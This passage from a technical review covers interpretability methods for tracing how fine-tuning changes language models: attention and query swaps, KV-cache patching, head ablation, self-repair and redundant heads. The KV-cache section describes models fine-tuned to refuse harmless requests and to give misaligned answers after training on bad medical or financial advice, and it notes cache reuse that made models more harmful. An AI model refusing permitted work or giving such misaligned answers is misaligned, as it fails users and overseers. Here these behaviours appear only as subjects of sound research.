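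Gupta and colleagues list thirteen preset rules that their results didn't meet. Their record of the rules has no external timestamps, so readers can't verify the dates. Even so, the list makes it much easier to judge which findings are secure.

### Queries, keys and values separately

The last three rows of the table separate routing from content within the middle layers. Exchanging queries and keys together gives exactly the same result as exchanging the attention patterns. Exchanging queries alone moved about half of the difference in both models, more than exchanging keys alone did. Exchanging values had an effect of between 0.21 and 0.38, smaller than that of exchanging patterns in every case. The researchers had expected this effect to stay below 0.3, but it was larger for Tulu. Value vectors are comparable here because one checkpoint came directly from the other.

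In Tulu, the change in the queries seems to have been nearly the same on every prompt. The researchers averaged the difference between the two checkpoints' queries at the last position across prompts, which gave one fixed vector per layer. Adding these vectors recovered 0.51 and 0.50 of the behavioural difference, as much as exchanging the actual queries did. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. In OLMo, the fixed vectors recovered only 0.23 and 0.24, less than half as much as exchanging the actual queries. Much of the change in OLMo's queries therefore probably depends on the prompt.

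### How the copies and swaps fit together

Copying weights had almost no effect, while swapping attention had a large one. As in the example of the hint, both results are expected if training mainly changed the inputs to the heads.

The weight copies compared models before and after SFT or full instruction tuning, mainly in the readers and writers, whereas the swaps compared the DPO and RL checkpoints, mainly in layers below the readers. The parts tested partly overlap, because two of the three writers found in Llama are in layer 15, one of Tulu's middle layers.

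Most likely, pretraining produces the heads and later training changes when and how strongly other layers activate them. The evidence is fairly strong for SFT, where adding a vector in layer 12 activated the heads without any change to the weights. It is weaker for RL, because the swap shows that attention in the middle layers matters but not whether RL changed those layers' own query weights or only the inputs from the layers below. Copying the query and key weights of layers 10 to 15 between the DPO and RL checkpoints could distinguish these possibilities, but Gupta and colleagues report weight copies only for the earlier stages.

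### Patching cached keys and values

A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In a standard transformer, earlier positions influence later ones only through this cache, so one checkpoint can process the prompt and another can use the resulting cache to write the answer.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, each separately on 12 behaviours, then exchanged caches between the original and fine-tuned versions of each model in both directions. They patched the cache for the prompt without its last token, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and the generated answer.

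| Trained behaviour | Original model with the fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with the original cache |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions: answering in German, writing in lower case, refusing harmless requests, reasoning when told not to | Mostly shows the behaviour | Mostly loses it |
| Dispositions: misaligned answers after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice; agreeing with false claims | Shows it to a substantial degree with at least the whole prompt patched | Mostly loses it |
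| Capabilities: extracting records, parsing sentences, transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words | Mostly lacks it, with partial success on transcription | Mostly keeps it |

For example, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time after training on bad medical advice. The original model never did, but it gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout. Some behaviours in the table did not fully follow the cache. Lower-case writing transferred only partly in Qwen2.5, and Llama still reasoned step by step with the original cache, perhaps because the original model already did this fairly often.

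When the researchers also replaced the cache of the generated answer, so that the fine-tuned models used the original model's cache throughout, the models lost much of their ability to extract records and parse sentences. In the parsing task, 17–41% of the answers became repetitive loops. These failures may therefore come partly from a mismatch between the cache and the model using it.

To find the positions that mattered, Loos and Eberle extended the patch one token at a time. At each step they compared the model's predictions with those of the original and fine-tuned models on a fixed answer. If $D_O$ and $D_F$ are the average Kullback-Leibler divergences from these two models, their score is

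$$s=\frac{D_O}{D_F+D_O},$$

which is 0 when the predictions match the original model and 1 when they match the fine-tuned one.

The score changed suddenly at a few positions. In Qwen2.5, these were tokens of the system prompt, including the model's name, and the chat-template tokens around the user's message. The message itself usually had little effect. The last prompt token was especially important for the dispositions, so patching the whole prompt transferred them better than patching everything except that token. Qwen3.5 had no system prompt, and almost all the shift for conventions and dispositions came at the template tokens just before the answer.

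These tokens were the same in every training example, so fine-tuning may have stored the behaviour at their positions. The score is less direct evidence than the generated answers, because it can also change when the predictions become less like those of both models.

The results also depend on the learning rate used for fine-tuning. At $10^{-5}$, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 stopped answering in German when it used the original model's cache. At $10^{-4}$ it still answered in German 64% of the time, and at $2\times10^{-4}$, 86%. Transfer in the other direction, from the fine-tuned model's cache to the original model, remained high at 78–97%. Stronger training seems to make the behaviour less dependent on the prompt's cache, even when the fine-tuned model's cache alone would be enough to produce it.

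### Why a cache patch does not separate routing from content

A cache patch replaces both keys and values, so it can change routing and content at once. If the original model starts answering in German after the patch, its heads may be attending to different prompt tokens or receiving different content from the same tokens.

Loos and Eberle always moved keys and values together. They report that Lin and colleagues (2026) reused base models' caches in instruction-tuned versions, which made most of the models more harmful, and found that the values mattered more than the keys. It is unclear whether the values also matter more for the 12 behaviours. This could be tested by exchanging only the keys and then only the values, as Gupta and colleagues did in the middle layers. In Qwen3.5, this would be possible in only 8 of the 32 layers, because the others keep a combined summary of the text instead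 of separate keys and values for each token.

The cache patch separates the processing of earlier tokens from the processing of the token that the model is about to generate. For the conventions, the original weights were enough for generating that token once the fine-tuned model had processed the earlier ones. The patch doesn't separate a head's own weights from its inputs, because the cached keys and values reflect changes in both.

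### Attention change and causal importance

Many studies of fine-tuning measure how much attention changed but do not intervene on it. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compares such measurements with estimates of causal importance. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, using two datasets per task. They averaged the change in attention over the heads in each layer.

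Edge attribution patching was used to estimate the importance of each connection between components, using gradients to approximate how the output would change if the connection's signal came from a corrupted prompt. The 400 connections with the largest estimated effects were then tested with actual patches. In three of the six datasets, patching these connections reduced performance by 79–86%, while patching 400 random ones reduced it by 44–67%.

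The layers where attention changed most were often not the ones with the most important connections. Importance was also concentrated in fewer layers than the attention changes. This is a good reason not to choose layers only by how much their attention changed.

Changes in attention could still play a large part in the changes in behaviour. The importance scores measure how much each component matters to the fine-tuned model's performance, not to the difference between the two checkpoints. A head that does the same essential work before and after training would rank as important even though it can't explain an improvement. The scores also cover feed-forward blocks, which have no attention to change. A better test of this would exchange attention patterns between the checkpoints, layer by layer, and compare the effects with the size of the attention change.

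Attention can also stay similar while performance changes a lot. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on clean data with models fine-tuned on data containing errors. With 40% of the sentiment labels reversed, Qwen2-0.5B's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.7%. Across the models and tasks, attention remained comparatively stable, and the ranking of tokens by attention changed only slightly.

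This suggests that wrong labels mainly affect something other than routing, such as the content that heads write or the feed-forward blocks. But the measurements are averages over all heads and positions in a layer, which can hide a large change in one important head. No intervention tested whether the small changes in attention mattered.

Gupta and colleagues ran such a test on their reader heads. From the DPO to the RL checkpoint, the share of examples on which a reader attended most to the cued letter rose by about 0.05 in Tulu and 0.06 in OLMo. They then scaled the readers' attention to the cue in each checkpoint until this share matched the other checkpoint's. This shifted susceptibility by 36–37% of the difference between checkpoints in OLMo, but by none of it in Tulu, although the readers' attention had changed as intended. The rise in Tulu therefore accompanied the change in behaviour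 but was not enough to cause it. Part of the rise may reflect the answer the model was about to give, since even without a cue these heads attended more to the letter of the option the model chose.

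## Removing heads to test the claim

Ablation removes a head's routing and readout together, so a large effect shows that the head matters, but not which of the two stages differs between the runs. A large effect in one run also doesn't show that the head contributes to the difference. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in run 1 and 1 in run 2, and a head adds 3 in both. Removing the head lowers the logit differences to 2 and −2. The answer in run 2 flips, but the gap between the runs is still 4. Explaining a difference therefore requires ablating the head in both runs and measuring how much the gap shrinks.

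Researchers can also easily credit a head with a function that the ablation doesn't establish. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) trained small transformers on strings that each had several possible answers, with a short code indicating the right one. Zeroing each of the 16 heads at three points in training showed when they became important. Before the model learned to use the code, removing any one head raised the loss by about 0.02 at most. While the model was learning to use it, removing one head in the first layer raised the loss by 1.41 with ten answers per string and by 1.72 with twenty.

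Sahasrabudhe calls this a selector-routing head. The ablation is good evidence that the head became important, but not that its routing changed. A head that had always attended to the code and only later learned to write useful information about it would give the same result. With ten answers, removing any of the other three heads in the layer raised the loss by 1.27 to 1.30, so this head hardly stood out.

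### Removing one stage at a time

An ablation can be limited to a head's routing. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted text, replaces the attention probabilities of selected heads with equal weights on the current token and all earlier ones:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{i+1} \quad \text{for } j \le i,$$

with positions counted from zero. The head keeps its value vectors and writes their plain average, whatever the text says. The researchers did this to random sets of four, six or all eight heads in a layer, one layer at a time.

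The obvious counterpart would keep the attention and replace every value vector with the average $\bar v$. But attention probabilities sum to one, so the head output becomes

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,\bar v = \bar v.$$

Replacing every value vector with $\bar v$ gives the same head output as flattening the attention, if $\bar v$ is the average over the same tokens. Both interventions break the link between where a head attends and the values at those positions, so comparing their effects can't separate routing from values.

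Averaging over runs instead of over tokens solves this. Each matched position keeps its own average, such as the mean attention on option B or the mean value vector there. Averaging the attention removes the change in routing between runs but keeps the head's average attention pattern, while averaging the values removes the change in content but keeps the differences between tokens. The table shows the results of applying each ablation to both runs of the two-token example used for the algebraic split.

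| Ablation in both runs | Run 1 | Run 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | −0.65 | −2.05 |
| Whole head set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention flattened over tokens | 0.50 | −0.75 | −1.25 |
| Attention averaged over the two runs | 1.25 | −0.625 | −1.875 |
| Values averaged over the two runs | 0.40 | 0.225 | −0.175 |

Flattening the attention removes 0.80 of the difference because it takes attention away from token 1, where the value changed. The routing barely changed between the runs. A large effect from flattening therefore shows that the head depends on selective attention, not that its attention differs between the runs.

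Averaging the attention over the runs removes only 0.175, and averaging the values removes 1.875, the same amounts that the symmetric split assigned to routing and values. The ablation also lets us measure the effect on the answer, not only on the head's output, because the later layers run on the altered output.

Flattening can also add content that a head does not normally write. A head that gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token, whose value vector is often close to zero, usually writes very little. With equal weights, it would collect content from the whole text and might write far more. The behaviour could then change because of this extra content rather than because it depended on the head's routing.

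### How to remove a head

A careful ablation has six steps:

1. Measure the behaviour of the intact model with a graded metric, such as a logit difference or the log-probability of the right answer.
2. Choose the candidate heads on one part of the prompts.
3. Replace each candidate's slice of the input to the output projection, and leave the projection's bias in place.
4. Measure the change on prompts that played no part in the choice.
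5. Repeat the measurement with random heads, and with other heads from the same layers as the candidates.
6. Repeat it on a task that should not need these heads.

A head's output can be replaced with zero, an average or a sampled output. Zero is the easiest, but the model may never have received such an input in training. Suppose one number in a head's output is 9 in run 1 and 11 in run 2. Replacing it with 0 takes it far outside this range, and later layers may fail because something they always receive is missing. Replacing it with the average, 10, removes only the part that varies. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and mean replacement as doses of the same treatment, places them on a common scale, and separates doses within the natural range from those far outside it.

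When a head's output is replaced with its average over a set of prompts, the set has to cover both kinds of run equally. If most of the prompts resemble run 1, the replacement gives run 2 some of run 1's content, and the experiment becomes a weak form of patching. The average may also be a vector that the model would never produce. Resampling avoids this by copying the head's output from another prompt, but that output may favour a particular answer, so the test has to be repeated with many prompts.

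A conclusion that holds under two kinds of replacement is less likely to be an artifact of either. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used both zero and mean replacement on the heads that contribute most to the answer letter in multiple-choice questions. They chose the heads using one set of questions and removed them on another. In Llama-3.1-8B, both replacements lowered the probability of the correct letter by about the same amount, while removing random heads from the same layers changed little. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

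### An audit of GPT-2 small

Huang tested how much these precautions matter, starting from existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after the output projection had already mixed the heads. This mistake is easy to miss in GPT-2 small because the attention block has 768 numbers both before and after the projection, so the code runs without an error.

The model had to continue a repeated sequence of four words, predicting w4 after "w1 w2 w3 w4 . w1 w2 w3". Huang ablated all 144 heads with the faulty code, which ablated after the projection, and again with code that zeroed the head's slice before the projection. The two sets of effects were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.057 and no overlap between their five most important heads.

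To guard against this, Huang's code checks before each experiment that the ablation zeroes the chosen head's slice, leaves every other number in the projection's input unchanged, and has no effect once switched off.

The audit also shows why the metric should be graded. GPT-2 small continued the sequence correctly on 99.5% of copying prompts but answered none of 200 simple additions correctly. Removing heads therefore can't lower its accuracy on the additions. Accuracy on the copying task can fall, but it wouldn't reflect a loss of confidence too small to change the model's top-ranked word. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

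Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts and tested them on another 100. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set. The table also gives results for DistilGPT2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the faulty ablation with the correct one | 0.057 | 0.001 |
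| Effect of the selected heads on new prompts, nats | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Effect of random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Effect of other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Effect of the selected heads on copying minus their effect on addition | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| p-value of that last difference | 0.078 | 0.001 |

An effect of 0.412 nats means removing one of the selected heads lowered the probability of the right word by about a third. None of the 2,000 comparison sets in GPT-2 had an effect as large, which gives a p-value of 0.001, the lowest possible with 1,000 draws of each kind. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on the two halves of the prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.974. These results are strong evidence that the selected heads matter for the task.

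This result is much weaker evidence that the selected heads matter for copying in particular. From the figures in the table, removing a selected head from GPT-2 also lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27 nats. The difference between the tasks was larger than for most random sets, but with a p-value of 0.078 it could easily be due to chance. Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, having decided beforehand to report the result whatever it was. The difference fell to 0.056 nats, and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads did seem specific to copying.

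The location of the heads adds to the doubt. Three of the five are in GPT-2's first layer, where no head can be an induction head, because induction heads depend on the output of a head in an earlier layer. Huang doesn't claim that these three perform the copying. They may supply something that copying needs, such as information about the previous token, but they may just as well do something that almost any prediction needs.

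Addition is also a poor control task because the model can't add, and a drop in the log-probability of an answer it never gives is hard to interpret. A task that the model does well without copying would be a better test. The effects for each set of five are averages over heads removed one at a time, so the audit doesn't show what happens when all five are removed together.

### Removal and recovery

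Heads can pass a removal test without being able to carry the difference between two runs, so Li and colleagues required both. In the experiments with 200 Bs and Cs, they looked for heads behind the change in the logit difference when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. Their removal score compares this change before and after ablation:

$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|}.$$

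A score of 1 means the count no longer affects the logit difference. This is the right measure for comparing two runs, because a head that adds the same amount in both would score 0. The recovery score is the match score described earlier, averaged over patches in both directions. These patches replaced the heads' complete outputs with averages from the other count.

Ablation and patching can mislead in different ways. Ablation may remove an effect just by disrupting the model, which doesn't show that the heads can produce a change in the right direction. Patching the heads may change the answer even if other components would preserve the effect without them.

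Testing every set of heads was impossible, so the researchers narrowed the choice in stages. They ranked Pythia-410M's 384 heads by how much each head's projection on the answer direction changed with the count, tested the top 192 one at a time, and kept the best 48. From these they built a set of up to 12 heads by repeatedly adding the one that most improved the average of the two scores.

| Order of the symbols | Heads in the set | Removal | Recovery | Removal with random heads |
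|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 0.020 |
| Cs first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 0.043 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.061 |
| Random | 6 to 8 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.069 |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones. In every order, removing the selected heads gave a far higher removal score than removing the random ones, so a small set of heads accounts for much of the effect at the last position of the prompt. When the researchers removed the same heads only at the positions of the symbols, the removal score was at most 0.06.

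The usual split between selection and test prompts provided new sequences only in the random order. Each of the other three orders allows only one sequence for a given pair of counts, such as 50 Bs followed by 150 Cs, so the test prompts were the same as the selection prompts. The researchers also tested the sets on three other pairs of counts, where removal averaged between 0.61 and 0.84, depending on the order.

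The heads that appear responsible depend partly on the test. When Li and colleagues selected heads for removal alone, the average removal score rose from 0.836 to 0.890, but recovery fell from 0.868 to 0.645. Selecting for recovery alone raised recovery to 0.895 and lowered removal to 0.725. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap with the original sets was 0.58 when selecting for removal and 0.65 when selecting for recovery. An ablation study may therefore miss heads that a patching study would find, and vice versa.

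### Changing the replacement

The removal scores above come from zeroing, and the recovery scores from averages. In separate 32-bit experiments, Li and colleagues kept the heads fixed and tried eight combinations of replacements. For removal, they used zeros, the average over both counts, or outputs sampled from either count. For recovery, they used an average, the output from the matching prompt, sampled outputs, or outputs drawn from a normal distribution with the same averages and correlations as the real ones.

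They sampled the selected heads' outputs in two ways, either copying them all from the same prompt or taking each from a different prompt. The second method destroys any coordination between the heads. If it had a much larger effect than the first, the later layers would probably depend on the combination of outputs and not only on each head separately.

| Order of the symbols | Lowest removal score | Lowest recovery score |
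|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

All the scores are well above zero, so the heads matter whichever replacement one uses. But Li and colleagues had set thresholds for a successful set of 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for recovery, and the lowest removal score is below 0.85 in every order. Whether a set of heads counts as a full explanation can therefore depend on the choice of replacement, which many papers mention only in passing.

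### From symbols to sentences

Heads found with artificial prompts may be irrelevant to ordinary language. To test this, Li and colleagues gave Pythia-410M prompts containing sixteen short reports about an object, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and asked which state more of the reports supported. Each state word appeared eight times in every prompt, so the model couldn't succeed by counting words. It answered 77.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

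The researchers then removed eight heads they had selected only on the B and C prompts, with "yes" and "no" as the two answers. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and removing eight heads selected on the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2. In a later version with more topics and wordings, removing the heads selected on symbols lowered accuracy by 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2.

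These results support some transfer from symbols to language. However, the first experiment lacks the confidence intervals that the researchers' own criteria required, and the model averages in the second also lack them. The main uncertainty is what the heads do. Both tasks end in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads may help the model produce one of these words without processing any evidence.

Another of their experiments makes this explanation more plausible. Heads selected with "various" and "successful" as the answers had an average removal score of 0.77 when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 0.38 when they were "cat" and "dog". If the heads only compared the numbers of symbols, the choice of answer words should matter less. Repeating the reports task with other answer words would help decide between the explanations.

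### When later layers compensate

Ablation can make a head look less important than it is, because of an effect researchers call self-repair. For example, a head may add 3 to the logit difference, measured by direct projection, while removing it lowers the difference by only 1.

An early example of compensation came from the task in which GPT-2 small has to predict "Alice" after a sentence about Alice and Bob. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* recounts that when the heads that copy the name were removed, a backup head took over part of the copying, and heads that normally make the name less likely did so less strongly. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found compensation between whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B. They called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical Greek monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

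*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides the compensation into parts. If $m$ is the intact model's preference for the right answer and $D$ is the sum of the removed heads' direct contributions, then the preference after ablation is

$$m_{\text{ablated}} = m - D + R + B + N.$$

$R$ is the gain from components that normally suppress the answer and now do so less, $B$ is the additional support from the remaining components, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. With ten retrieval heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the three parts together restored 0.97 logits, of which $B$ supplied 0.51. With twenty or more heads removed, $B$ was at least twice as large as $R$.

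The normalisation contributes because removing a head usually makes the final residual stream shorter, and dividing by a smaller number increases the effect of everything that remains. Suppose the writes add up to 9 along the answer direction, the head supplies 3 of this, and the normalisation divides by 3. The logit difference is then 3. Without the head the sum is 6, but if the divisor falls to 2.5, the logit difference is 2.4. Removing a head that supplied a third of the sum therefore lowers the logit difference by only a fifth.

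The term "self-repair" suggests that the model reacts to damage, which isn't always true. Suppose one head writes 3 and a later head reads this and writes −2. Removing the first head also removes the −2, so the total falls by only 1. No component has compensated for the removal, because the first head's net effect was only 1. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that later layers correct earlier ones several times on nearly all tokens in runs without ablation. Some apparent repair may therefore be the loss of a correction that was already present before the head was removed.

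Compensation is a particular problem when comparing two runs, because it may differ between them. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference in both runs, and when it is removed, later layers make up for 2 of this in run 1 but nothing in run 2. Removing the head then lowers the logit difference by 1 in run 1 and by 3 in run 2. This gap comes from the later layers, though it could look as if the head does more in run 2. Comparing the ablation effect with the head's direct contribution in each run would expose the discrepancy. Holding the later components at their original outputs during the ablation would then show which of them caused it.

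### Redundant heads and joint ablation

Removing a head may also have no effect because another head performs the same function. In 2019, Michel and colleagues showed that one can remove many heads from a trained model without hurting its overall performance. Huang points out that the removed heads were not necessarily idle.

A later feed-forward block may respond fully as soon as either of two heads has written to it. Removing either head alone then changes nothing, even on a graded metric, and only removing both reveals that the behaviour depends on them. A study that ablates heads one at a time would miss both.

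Testing all combinations of heads soon becomes impossible, since GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 481 million sets of five. One solution, which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* credits to Gong and colleagues, is to remove the main heads first and then ablate the others again. Heads whose removal now has a larger effect than before are probably backups.

You can't predict the effect of a set of heads by adding up the effects of the individual heads. Li and colleagues tested this on pools of eight heads by measuring all 256 subsets of each pool. Depending on the order of the symbols, between 17% and 31% of the steps that added a head to a subset made the combined removal and recovery score worse. A longer list of individually important heads can therefore explain less than a shorter one.

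Joint ablation removes many heads at once, which damages a model in general ways. Each control set must therefore contain as many heads as the selected set, and the researcher should remove those heads together too. Even a clear result, such as the loss of retrieval after disabling 50 heads, shows only that the heads matter as a group.

### Heads that matter but do not transfer

Before assigning a role to a head, researchers often check that ablating it impairs the behaviour, that a simple classifier can read the relevant information from its output, and that restoring the output recovers the behaviour. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests whether heads that meet all three conditions can also transfer the supposed computation to another prompt.

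The study tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. Quirke first looked for heads whose removal hurt performance on one kind of question more than on the others. A control set of factual questions brought the total to 18 combinations of model and question type. In 13 of them, removing the five best heads caused damage specific to that type.

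Qwen's answers about clock times seemed a promising case. Removing the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 for any other type of question. One head in the first layer was particularly important. Quirke repaired 82% of the damage from removing it by restoring its original output at the prompt positions, but only 6% by restoring it at the answer positions.

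Quirke then copied this head's output from a prompt that asked the model to add times into one that asked it to subtract them. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209 nats. As a control, Quirke copied the output from another subtraction prompt, which raised the same log-probability by 1.338 nats. The copied output evidently carried something general about the source prompt, not the instruction to add.

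Eight heads or sets of heads in Quirke's main comparison met all three earlier conditions, with repair at the prompt positions, but none transferred the computation. In Llama, and in Mistral's questions about dates, the copied output either barely changed the source answer's score or lowered it. In Mistral's comparisons, the controls changed the scores about as much as the real transfer did.

This is not very surprising for two of the eight heads, which are in the first layer and receive only the embeddings of single tokens. Such a head can pass on that a certain word occurred, and later layers may depend heavily on that information, but the head comes too early to contain the result of much processing. The failure of heads in later layers is better evidence that a head can pass the first three tests without holding a portable computation.

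The tests covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, with 25 questions of each type. They may also have been unable to detect a portable state in these conditions. To check this, Quirke took a vector known to represent a task and added it to Qwen's residual stream. This raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The transfer tests on heads were all of the second, harder kind.

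Quirke overrode the instruction in a small model trained to add and subtract by adding a vector to the residual stream. The model then gave the other operation's answer 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest control. This worked in one of three training runs; the other two had not formed a single strong state that the vector could reproduce. The method can detect a portable state in the residual stream, but this doesn't show that it would detect one in an attention head.

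The output patch in Ouro did move an answer from one prompt to another. But the patched heads carried a name they had already retrieved, which is probably easier to move than an instruction to compute an answer.
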